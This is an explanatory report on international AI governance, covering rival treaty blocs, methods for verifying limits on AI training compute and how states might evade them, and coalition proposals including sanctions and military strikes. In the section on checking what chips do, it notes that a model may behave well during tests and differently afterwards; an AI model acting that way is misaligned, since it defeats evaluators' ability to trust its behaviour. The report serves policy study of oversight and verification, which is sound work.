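Russia refused to join the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. It objected most to a rule that lets investigators in one country obtain data stored in another without asking the second country's government, if someone with the legal right to disclose the data agrees. Russia proposed a UN cybercrime treaty instead, and in December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start work on one. The United States and EU member states voted against it.

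The American and European governments then took part in the negotiations they had opposed. The resulting treaty, adopted without a vote in December 2024, covers many of the same offences as the Budapest Convention and, like it, sets up contact points that operate around the clock. Russia had wanted a much longer list of crimes. China, Russia and the EU were among more than 60 signatories when the treaty opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

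The older Budapest Convention kept growing despite the rival UN project, from about 65 parties in 2019 to about 80 in 2025. Some governments may have joined because the UN talks drew attention to cybercrime.

Parties to the Budapest Convention had less success with enforcement. For more than two decades, cybercriminals in Russia could attack foreign companies with little fear of extradition, and the parties had no penalty that would change this. The UN cybercrime treaty may not change it either, since it lets a state refuse to help on grounds such as its own security. Human rights groups also fear that governments will use the treaty's broad evidence-sharing rules to target critics. The two regimes came closer together partly because their members agreed on things that most states already did.

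### Two plans for the Moon

In 2020 the United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for exploring the Moon. About 60 countries had signed by the end of 2025. China and Russia announced their own project, the International Lunar Research Station, in 2021 and have signed up about a dozen other countries. Both sides want to build near the Moon's south pole, where ice could supply water and fuel.

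Since 2011, American law has barred NASA from working directly with China without special permission, so China could hardly have joined the American programme. Other countries have had more choice. Thailand and Senegal take part in the Chinese project and have also signed the Artemis Accords. Neither group has punished them for it, perhaps because neither requires much of its members.

The division could matter once both sides have equipment on the Moon. The Artemis Accords provide for safety zones, areas around a site where others should give notice and coordinate before they operate. A zone protects a base only if the other side respects it, and China and Russia have not accepted the accords. No court or agency has the power to settle a dispute over a patch of ice.

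The rival groups on AI have less law in common than the two lunar groups do. The United States, Russia and China are all parties to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids states to claim territory on the Moon or put nuclear weapons there. It also requires them to consult before doing anything that could harmfully interfere with another party's activities. No equivalent treaty on AI binds both the United States and China.

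### The case for several small groups

Some researchers doubt that governments should seek one broad agreement on AI. The *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, analysed 714 policy documents from the UN, the WTO, the OECD and NATO. It recommends cooperation in specific areas of AI, where governments can show practical results without first agreeing on broad principles.

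Small groups can also try things that a global body would take years to approve. The institutes can find out which tests give the same result in different laboratories, and the signatories of the Paris Call can learn what companies are willing to report. Japan's prime minister said after the Paris meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. If one approach clearly works better, other governments can copy it, although there is a risk that they will copy the cheapest one instead.

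The groups' memberships already overlap more than talk of two blocs suggests. Kenya helped found both WAICO and the network of AI institutes. Georgia signed the Council of Europe convention and later joined WAICO. Finland belongs to Pax Silica and supported the Paris Call. Officials from such countries can bring a test or reporting rule from one group to another, as long as neither group makes their country choose between the two.

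Brookings recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea work within Pax Silica where their interests match those of the United States, and build their own capabilities alongside it where they need them. The United States could respond by attaching conditions to chip sales. But it depends on these partners for chipmaking machines, materials and memory chips, so both sides would have reason to hold back.

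Two blocs might be easier to unite than ten separate states. In the ten-state example, the five states without limits each get 2.5. Any one of them would get only 1 if it alone joined the five restrained states, but every state would get 15 if all five joined together. A deal between the groups' leaders could bring in all five at once, without recruiting them one at a time until they pass the tipping point. The leaders would have to want the deal and be able to commit their members to it, and WAICO gives China no power to commit the other 37.

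Rivals have also agreed on narrow safety measures without settling their larger disputes. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after slow messages had added to the danger of the Cuban missile crisis. In 1972 they agreed on rules to keep their warships and aircraft from colliding or staging mock attacks on one another. These measures lasted without needing penalties because each side was safer if it kept them.

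The AI incident channel and shared testing methods belong with these measures. Limits on how capable an AI system may become do not, because a government that secretly broke them could gain a military or commercial lead. Narrow cooperation between rivals can make accidents less dangerous and perhaps build some trust, but it does not remove the incentive to break such limits.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to put AI high on the agenda when the country chairs the G20 in 2027. The G20 cannot bind its members, but they include the United States, China, the EU, India and Brazil, so leaders from both camps will attend.

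## How an AI agreement could be checked

A coalition can punish a violation only if somebody detects it. Air samples revealed illegal CFC-11 production in China, but they can't reveal an AI training run. A government that can't tell whether its rival is keeping to a limit on AI has little reason to keep to it itself. Any agreement would therefore need verification, meaning ways for states to check that others are complying. Most proposals start with chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them running for months.

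### What inspectors would have to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out a scheme in which each government declares its large data centres and the work they do. Inspectors then have to establish that the declared work took place, that it followed the rules, that the declared data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no large data centre is missing from the list. A government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. If three checks would each catch a violation 95 per cent of the time and the fourth only 30 per cent, the system would catch a careful cheat about 30 per cent of the time.

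The readiness estimates below come mostly from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and assume strong political support.

| Method | What it can show | How intrusive it is | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and supply-chain records | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Low; reveals business information | Under a year to set up |
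| Location signals from chips | Roughly where a chip is | Low | In limited commercial use; 2–4 years for a version secure against states |
| Inspection of data centres | Whether registered chips are present | High | Under a year for counting chips |
| Devices in or beside chips | What the chips are computing | Very high, unless the devices protect secrets | Pilots; roughly 1–5 years |
| Satellites and power records | Where large data centres are | Low for satellites; power records need a utility's help | Available now |
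| Interviews and whistleblowers | Potentially any violation | High for the staff involved | Can start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | High, and without consent | Already in use |

### From a compute limit to a number of chips

Many proposals limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². For comparison, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

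Inspectors can look for chips, though they can't see the operations the chips perform. An Nvidia H100, the usual chip for comparison, would perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second if it ran at about 40 per cent of its top speed at a common level of precision. At that rate, one chip would need 2.5 billion seconds, or about 29,000 days, to complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations. A thousand chips could finish it in about 29 days.

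Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, found proposed bans starting anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The same arithmetic shows how much that choice matters to an inspector:

| Size of training run | 100 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
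| 10²⁷ operations | 790 years | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

To enforce a limit of 10²⁷, inspectors would look for sites with around 100,000 H100s, which together draw about 130 megawatts. To enforce a limit of 10²⁴, they would have to find sites with around 100. The draft treaty bans any group of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent in other chips, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would take five years to complete a banned run, but only 18 days to reach the level that requires approval.

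### Counting the chips

New chips are easier to track than existing ones because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. If a factory refused to cooperate, the parties could try to cut off its supply of equipment.

Chips already in use are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If those million chips matched H100s and all worked together, they could perform 10²⁷ operations in 29 days. The untraced chips are probably scattered among many owners, and a single cluster of a million would draw about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. But a small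 fraction of them would be enough to break a limit set well below 10²⁷ operations.

A register shows where a chip should be, and a location signal can help confirm that it is there. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, a server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply 10 milliseconds after sending its message, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China.

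Industry and lawmakers disagree about whether such checks are ready. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require a way to locate exported chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) ("Nvidia privately told a congressman that it can track"). Nvidia never put this in writing and has not confirmed it.

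Nvidia's actions now give Foster's account some support. On 30 November the company said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies where chips are and already covers more than 100,000 of them (CBS News, *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). Days later, congressional leaders cleared the bill for inclusion in the annual defence package (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

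A tool that catches smugglers may still fail against a government, which might be able to extract the secret key that a chip uses to sign its replies. The government could then have a machine in Malaysia answer for a chip in China. Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips could withstand such an attack, and think that more secure ones would take at least two years to develop.

### Checking what the chips do

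Inspectors inside a data centre can compare serial numbers with the register without checking every chip. If an operator has secretly moved 500 of its 10,000 chips elsewhere, inspectors who look for 60 chips chosen at random from the register have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Cameras and guards at the exits can then detect whether chips leave between visits. Scher and Thiergart cite US–Russian arms treaties as a precedent for watching the gates of a sensitive site.

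None of this shows inspectors what the chips are computing. To show that, the operator could log every job and account for all the hours its chips were available. A site with 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month, slightly more than a run of 10²⁴ operations needs. If the operator proves that 600,000 of those hours went to running existing models, the remaining 120,000 are too few for a banned run. But six such sites could complete one by combining their unexplained hours. Developers are getting better at training a model across distant data centres, so inspectors would have to add up the unexplained hours across a whole country.

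Inspectors could test a log by rerunning a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trust and checking whether the results match. But they would need the operator's code and models, which may be among a government's most valuable secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says the ideal scheme would prove compliance while protecting both sides' most important secrets.

Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between chips, a method that requires no access to code. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer text questions need to exchange very little. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and restrict the connections between the groups. The chips could still answer questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would only have to check cables and network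 equipment. The restriction would hinder some permitted work, such as generating video, and it might stop working if developers found ways to train with less communication between chips.

More precise tools would sit in the chips or next to them. A network tap copies the data passing between chips so that a secure computer can compare it with the log. Power sensors estimate how hard the chips are working. A sealed box could hold a chip and a small monitoring processor, and destroy the chip if anyone tried to open the box. Baker and colleagues expect that governments could get around most of these tools until researchers improve them considerably.

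Some verification methods are now in trials. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo describes its pilot, which uses network taps and recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, has fitted racks of H100s with monitoring equipment for a government-funded team to attack. The team publishes its failures as well as its successes, which should make its results more informative than a developer's own account.

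Even perfect monitoring of training would not show how a finished model behaves. A secure computer can confirm that the model being tested is the one a company has deployed, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tried confidential testing of this kind with Anthropic. The tests themselves are less reliable, because a model may behave well during a test and differently afterwards. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) raises this difficulty, which is more basic than the exposure of secrets through monitoring that War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* discusses.

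### Finding sites that nobody declared

Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission, mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which look out of place on such a small building. In one study that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. A site with 1,000 chips is harder to identify because it has the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container and could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in 290 days.

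Power records have the same problem. A data centre uses electricity steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Researchers estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough to examine one by one, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. These estimates also depend on nobody hiding a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a determined state might conceal even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the upper end would be difficult.

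People may notice violations that satellites miss. A secret project needs chip engineers, AI researchers and builders, and any of them might report it. A whistleblower programme needs no new technology and could reveal any kind of violation. Its success depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are, so it works worst for small projects and in countries where informers face prison. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for contradictions in their accounts. Better lie detection might help, but governments could abuse it.

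Intelligence agencies can combine these clues with intercepted messages and hacked records. As with challenge inspections, a government may not want to reveal how it learned of a hidden site, and other coalition members then have to take the accusation on trust.

### How chips differ from nuclear material

A 1987 treaty banned only one of two Soviet nuclear missiles that had identical first stages. Help Net Security recounts that inspectors told the missiles apart by measuring neutrons. AI chips emit no comparable signal, so a stolen one is hard to tell from other computer equipment at a distance.

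Chips share some useful features with nuclear material. They are expensive, countable and hard to make, and a few companies control the supply. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". This is true of AI systems' capabilities, but much less true of the hardware that large training runs require.

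The comparison with nuclear weapons does not hold for software, because anyone who has a model's files can copy them in minutes, whereas making a second bomb takes more uranium. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Chip controls can therefore help prevent a dangerous model from being built, but they do much less once someone has stolen or released it. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to work that uses thousands of chips for months, and they warn that smaller uses of a frontier model could also be dangerous.

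The same chips can do permitted work one day and banned work the next. War on the Rocks compares this to biotechnology, where one fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Data centres are at least large and visible, but an inspector who studies one closely enough to rule out a violation may also learn how its owner builds models or supports the military.

The largest difference from nuclear agreements is that the amount of computing needed for AI keeps falling, while a nuclear weapon needs about as much enriched uranium as it did decades ago. Newer chips also fit the same work into smaller sites. For example, if their energy efficiency grew 1.6-fold each year, work that fills a 10-megawatt site today would need about 1 megawatt in five years. Satellites can find a site of the larger size but usually miss one of the smaller size.

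Algorithms are also improving. If they halved the compute needed each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take an eighth as many in three years, and 100 H100s could train it in 36 days instead of 290. A fixed limit would then allow much more capable models. If the limit were lowered, many more sites would be able to break it, and inspectors would have more sites to find.

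Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement could hold back a given capability forever. An agreement could give governments time to study new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Limits on chip production or on research into more efficient algorithms could give them more time, but limits on research would be much harder to check, since a few researchers can test some ideas on modest hardware.

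### Whether present methods are enough

Scher and colleagues say their draft treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. It relies on inspectors with continuous access to the chips, on intelligence agencies, and on shutting down whatever nobody can check. Baker and colleagues are more cautious and think that whistleblowers and interviews could give some assurance soon, but that governments need much better technical tools before they can be confident.

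Much of this disagreement is about how much useful computing an agreement would have to stop. Inspectors can easily confirm that a data centre has no power. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, argues that a pause in training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that the verification tools that would let them turn back on are missing. The blogger is not an expert, but Scher and Thiergart's readiness estimates support the point. More than a billion people use AI, so governments would find a shutdown far harder to accept than a limit on training alone.

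Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that a location device fitted beside existing chips would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Building the full set of monitoring features into new chips would take perhaps three to five years, and replacing most of the chips in use would then take more than a year. Two years later, the more ambitious tools are still being piloted. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) says the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. More funding could speed up development and installation. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues urge the US government to speed up the work, even though they aren't sure that slowing AI would be worthwhile.

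A first agreement could set its limit high enough that chip records and satellites would expose most violations, or require states only to declare their largest training runs. Nuclear negotiators made a similar choice in 1963, when they left underground tests out of the test ban treaty. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The Soviet Union offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven.

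## Proposals for an AI coalition that could enforce limits

If inspectors report a hidden data centre, somebody has to act on the report. No group of states can yet do that. Researchers have drafted several designs for a coalition that could, which differ mainly in who would start it and what states would lose by staying out.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want the United States and China to lead a halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Another proposal would have middle powers start without either country. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying countries that regulate AI properly and restricting trade with the rest. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes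 that middle powers build frontier AI together, which would give them more bargaining power over the rules, but it doesn't propose any limits itself.

| | US–China halt | Middle-power agreement | Certification | Joint development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | The US and China | Any willing states | A group of like-minded states | Middle powers with AI talent and data centres |
| Starting point | The two founders agree | Signatories have 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population | Can begin with a few states | No set threshold |
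| Main duty | Ban large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Accept similar limits and restrict AI trade with outsiders | License AI developers and large data centres | Contribute money, chips, data or staff |
| Gain from joining | Use of supervised chips and safe AI | Open AI trade with members | Access to members' AI markets and chips | Guaranteed access to the shared models |
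| Pressure on outsiders | Export controls and sanctions, then sabotage or force | Fixed steps up to full economic isolation; force in extreme cases | Bans on their AI products and on chip sales to them | None |
| Decisions | Consensus of the US and China | Penalties set in advance for each breach | A board with seats for leading AI states and others | Appointed managers, overseen by members |

### A halt led by the United States and China

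Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later add other states. A technical body would track chips, check how their owners use them and define which research is prohibited. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, and further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³. New runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval on site from both American and Chinese inspectors.

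The proposal includes the ban on research because better algorithms would undo a limit on computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and runs smaller than that need no approval. They think governments could enforce the ban because few people can do this research. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff.

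The founders would control most of what outsiders need. If the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, it might last a couple of years. If both countries and their allies joined, an outsider could hardly buy or make advanced chips. In the ten-state example with two large states, a small state joins as soon as both large ones accept limits.

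The MIRI draft is weaker on disputes between the founders. If the United States suspected a secret Chinese data centre, an inspection would need China's vote. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority of the council votes to stop it. To compensate, the draft gives both founders all the data that the technical body collects and lets each gather its own intelligence. The United States might well discover the violation, but it would have to respond without the council.

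Updating the limits could cause similar trouble. The head of the technical body can tighten a limit immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both founders approve it. As algorithms improved, either founder could weaken the agreement just by refusing to update it, much as Russia has done in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

Neither government is close to accepting such a halt, so Scher and colleagues outline a gradual route. It starts with a joint declaration by the two leaders and voluntary tracking of chips. The second stage adds secure channels between officials, yearly confidential reports on powerful systems and advance notice of large training runs. Negotiations on binding limits would follow. The US–China incident channel would belong to the second stage.

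### Starting without either superpower

Middle powers may not want to wait for the United States and China. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that they have little chance of winning a race to superintelligence and mostly cannot make a superpower stop on their own. They may resort to what it calls the "Vassal's Wager", backing one superpower and hoping it wins. This works only if that superpower develops superintelligence first, keeps control of it, avoids a devastating war and then respects its allies' independence.

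A follow-up proposal offers middle powers an alternative: an agreement that takes effect only once its signatories account for at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population. Members would then restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders, and imports of AI services from them. They would also agree in advance on a penalty for each dangerous step an outsider might take. The penalties would range from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and complete economic isolation.

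The table estimates which groups would meet the threshold, using rounded 2025 figures and market exchange rates.

| Group | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Meets both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
| The same group with Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan | 34% | 21% | Yes |
| EU and India | 22% | 23% | Yes |
| India, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea, Australia, Brazil, Mexico and Indonesia | 20% | 29% | Barely |
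| United States and China | 43% | 21% | Yes |

The EU and India could start the agreement by themselves. The rich democracies have more than enough economic output but would need several populous countries to join them. This gives poorer countries bargaining power over the terms, which they lacked when FATF wrote its banking standards. But the EU belongs to Pax Silica, and India signed its San Francisco Declaration, so either would risk a quarrel with the United States by joining the agreement.

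The threshold measures a coalition's size, but the coalition's leverage would come mainly from its place in the AI supply chain. A coalition large enough to meet the threshold would probably include some important suppliers. Any group that includes the EU includes the Netherlands, where ASML, a maker of chipmaking machines, is based. A group without the EU would struggle to reach 20 per cent of world output unless it included Japan or South Korea, which make equipment and memory chips. Withholding these goods would slow the construction of new chip factories, but chips already in American and Chinese data centres would keep working. The superpowers might also build their own supply chains within several years.

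Supporters expect the coalition to grow because each new member raises the penalty for staying out. Eventually one superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, leaving it isolated as the last holdout. The ten-state example describes the same tipping process. In that example, however, if outsiders can retaliate, a state joins only when more than half of the others are members. A coalition with a fifth of the world economy would probably have to become much larger before its trade penalties persuaded reluctant states to join. Until then, its members would lose trade, and some might leave.

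### Certification as a condition of trade

Trager and colleagues would leave the regulation of AI companies to national governments. A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries that apply them, somewhat as FATF judges whether a country's laws against money laundering work. Each certified country would license three things:

- frontier models, for example those trained with more than 10²⁴ operations;
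- the companies that train them;
- data centres above a certain size, such as 1,000 advanced chips.

The MIRI draft would make training illegal above 10²⁴ operations. The certification proposal would only require developers to have a licence above that threshold, so it would make frontier AI safer without stopping it. Governments would find this much easier to accept. Countries without expert regulators could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

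Members would refuse products that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. The organisation could strengthen the scheme by certifying only countries that write these bans into their own law. The penalty would apply automatically unless governments organised to prevent it, whereas most penalties require governments to organise a response to each violation.

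Trager and colleagues accept that fewer states might agree to such a strict rule at first. If one important market withdrew, a series of changes could follow, leaving only the weaker version or nothing. A powerful country might also demand an exemption, as the United States did from the global minimum tax.

Customs officers would struggle to apply the import ban to ordinary goods, because a car designed with an uncertified AI model looks like any other car. The ozone treaty's parties gave up a similar ban for this reason. Members could more easily ban AI services and chip sales, which have identifiable sellers, but people could still download open-weight models from uncertified countries.

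The scheme also covers only civilian AI, because Trager and colleagues expect progress on military AI to be slower. Certification might prevent careless work by private firms, but a government that wanted a decisive military advantage could regulate those firms well enough to stay certified while its armed forces pursued superintelligence.

### Building AI to gain a say

Abecassis and colleagues start from the fact that middle powers lack computing power. Among the large clusters that Epoch AI had recorded by October 2025, those in the United States had the computing power of about 1,079,000 H100 chips. China's had the equivalent of 231,000, and those of the other six G7 countries together had the equivalent of 79,000. Abecassis and colleagues projected that the largest training run would cost $6.6 billion by 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading cluster would cost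 more than $20 billion. They think almost no middle power could sustain that spending alone, but a group could share it.

The partnership would have a few central laboratories and use data centres across its member countries. Members would get rights to the models, perhaps in proportion to what they paid in. It would recruit partly by appealing to researchers who dislike how the big companies work. Of the 100 most cited machine learning researchers, 87 come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. This figure overstates how many might move, because it includes people who left those countries long ago and settled in the United States.

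A working model would give the partners something to offer in negotiations and protect them if a foreign government cut off their access. Their companies and public services would also get cheaper AI, even if the partners never quite caught up. The partnership can keep its main benefit for members, so it avoids the free-rider problem more easily than an agreement on limits does.

The largest weakness is that the partners would train their models on American chips, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge. The EU plans five sites with at least 100,000 advanced chips each, or at least half a million in total, a small fraction of the world's frontier AI chips. The United States could slow the project by restricting chip sales, though the partners could withhold chipmaking equipment in return.

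Forethought, a research organisation, advises middle powers against building their own frontier AI because catching up with the United States looks very hard. It suggests they bargain for access to frontier AI and invest in what powerful AI will need, such as factories, robots and semiconductors. One of its ideas for making an American promise of access credible is to put US data centres where other countries could easily attack them. Brookings suggests middle powers make binding promises to buy AI from one another's companies, which would give those companies revenue and data without requiring one giant project.

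Joint development could also make a later halt harder to negotiate, because one more frontier project would have to stop and its owners would have spent billions on it. Abecassis and colleagues hope instead that a responsible project would push its rivals to become safer as they compete for scarce researchers. That could improve how companies behave, but it would not give the partners a way to stop a rival that ignored the example.

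### When a powerful outsider presses one member

The United States could try to break a middle-power coalition by dealing with its members separately. Japan and South Korea depend on American military protection, and many other members depend on American markets or cloud services. China can also apply pressure, as it did when it helped make the EU retreat over airline emissions.

A powerful outsider can also offer rewards. Chatham House, a London policy institute, describes how the United Arab Emirates gave up its hopes of full technological independence in return for privileged access to American AI and large investments in data centres. The UAE had money and energy to bargain with and got a good deal. A coalition that asks such a country to restrict its trade with the United States would have to offer something comparable.

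Supporters of the middle-power agreement reply that all members would escalate together, so no country would provoke the superpower alone. Fixing the penalties in advance also saves members from negotiating under pressure. Members could still refuse to carry out the penalties, much as the EU left its law on joint retaliation unused in the shipping dispute.

Supporters have also suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. These would hold the coalition together only if the remaining members imposed them. The penalties would also give cautious governments a reason not to join. Supporters concede that the plan depends on governments believing that superintelligence could destroy them or end their independence. A government that believed this would be much harder to buy off.

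A coalition led by both the United States and China would face less of this danger, since no outsider could put comparable pressure on its members, but it would depend on the two countries continuing to cooperate. A certification scheme would fall in between. If the United States helped to found it, most outsiders would want access, but if the United States stayed out, it would face the same pressure as the middle-power agreement.

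### A government that expects to win

Trade penalties work when a government weighs them against ordinary gains and losses, but a government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance might accept enormous temporary losses to get it.

In the ten-state example, each trade link is worth 1.5 a year, so a state cut off by all nine others loses 13.5 a year. Suppose the state thinks it is three years from superintelligence, values success at 1,000 and gives itself a 10 per cent chance of succeeding. It would lose 40.5 from isolation over that time, but its expected gain is 100, so it carries on. If the state also sees a 10 per cent chance that its project ends in a disaster with a loss of 2,000, that adds an expected loss of 200, and it stops.

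But the government may expect a rival to build superintelligence anyway, with the same risk of disaster. If it thinks its own project adds nothing to that risk, stopping would not spare it the 200. It then compares only 100 with 40.5, and carries on. Fear of superintelligence can therefore hold a government back only if it also believes that others will stop. Inspections can give it reason to believe this, whereas stronger sanctions alone would have to outweigh a prize that some leaders may consider almost unlimited.

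MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) accepts that the threat of punishment will not deter some governments and companies. It argues that a coalition would have to make building superintelligence impossible for them, much as wartime allies set out to defeat an enemy. Its examples of wartime cooperation include the alliance of the Soviet Union with Britain and the United States against Nazi Germany, and the truce between China's Nationalists and Communists to fight Japan. Governments have accepted huge costs in an emergency. The Second World War, at its peak, cost the United States more than 40 per cent of its yearly economic output.

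These cases show that bitter rivals can cooperate against a common enemy, but Germany had invaded the Soviet Union and Japan had attacked China before or while the partnerships formed. By contrast, governments still disagree about how dangerous superintelligence is, and many see it as a prize. MIRI acknowledges that the threat is not yet clear, and not external like a hostile army, but hopes it will become clear in time to act.

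The argument about timing is stronger. Economic pressure is most likely to work while superintelligence still looks distant and a government has little to gain from a few more years of work. Once leaders think they are close, they have more reason to resist the pressure. This favours setting up trade rules early, although governments are least likely to feel urgency then.

### Companies and researchers that move

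Limits in some countries could drive AI work to others, just as shipowners have moved their registrations to countries with lax rules. A company could open a laboratory in a country outside the agreement, hire researchers who are leaving member states and undercut competitors that pay for safety checks. MIRI adds that these competitors might then lobby their own governments to stay out of the agreement.

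Under its draft, members would forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach, equip or help banned research anywhere, including abroad, and a researcher who broke the rule could face arrest. Members would also pay former AI developers to do safer work. A programme set up in 1994 did something similar for Soviet nuclear scientists, to keep them from selling their skills to other governments.

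A lack of computing power would limit most laboratories that moved abroad to escape the rules. A few researchers can move in a day, but they would still need thousands of chips, and a coalition that included the main suppliers could refuse to sell to them. Members would also check that nobody abroad was renting their chips for banned work. The coalition could offer countries that obeyed the rules supervised access to its data centres, so that obeying would not mean giving up AI.

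These proposals work much better if the United States and China both join. If either stayed out, it could offer researchers money, chips and a large market, and the coalition would have little chance of isolating it. If only middle powers imposed limits, their researchers might move to the superpowers.

### Strikes in the name of self-defence

Both the MIRI draft and the middle-power agreement allow force as a last resort. The MIRI draft would let a member act on credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the coalition, was trying to build superintelligence. It could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize chips or bomb a data centre. The member would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not occupy territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to treat a measured strike as aggression.

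This promise would not bind a country that had never joined, so that country could retaliate if attacked, and China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. The legal basis for an attack is also disputed. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence when an armed attack occurs, and lawyers disagree about how early a state may strike. The middle-power agreement would treat the most dangerous AI research as equivalent to an imminent armed attack, which extends that right much further than many governments would accept.

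MIRI's *Summary* (2026) replies that a government that fears for its survival may strike whether or not a treaty allows it. A treaty could make war less likely by giving that government inspections, a way to settle disputes and milder penalties to try first. Under the draft, an accused member must give an explanation within five days. Clear rules might also stop a state from crossing a line by accident.

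Those are good reasons to have inspections and a fast dispute procedure, but they don't show that a treaty should authorise strikes in advance. A mistaken accusation could start a war, and a government could use the clause as an excuse to attack a rival's industry. Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent, but inspectors lost access to the damaged sites afterwards. Bombing an AI data centre could similarly destroy the chips while making the next project harder to find.

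Most middle powers could not credibly threaten a superpower with force. A few have nuclear weapons, but a threat to use them over a training run would be hard to make precise and catastrophic to carry out. A coalition of middle powers would have to rely on economic pressure, and it could lose its best argument for joining if members thought it might draw them into a war.

### Power inside the coalition

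A body strong enough to stop superintelligence would have a great deal of power over everyone else. Under the MIRI draft, an amendment would take effect once the United States and China both agreed to it, and other members would not have the usual right to keep to the old text. They could not easily escape by leaving, because a departing state would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and would still face possible attack.

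The council would review whether a military strike was justified, but it decides by consensus, so a founder such as the United States or China could apparently block a finding against its own strike. Governments would also gain new powers to track researchers and monitor computing within their countries, and could misuse these powers against critics.

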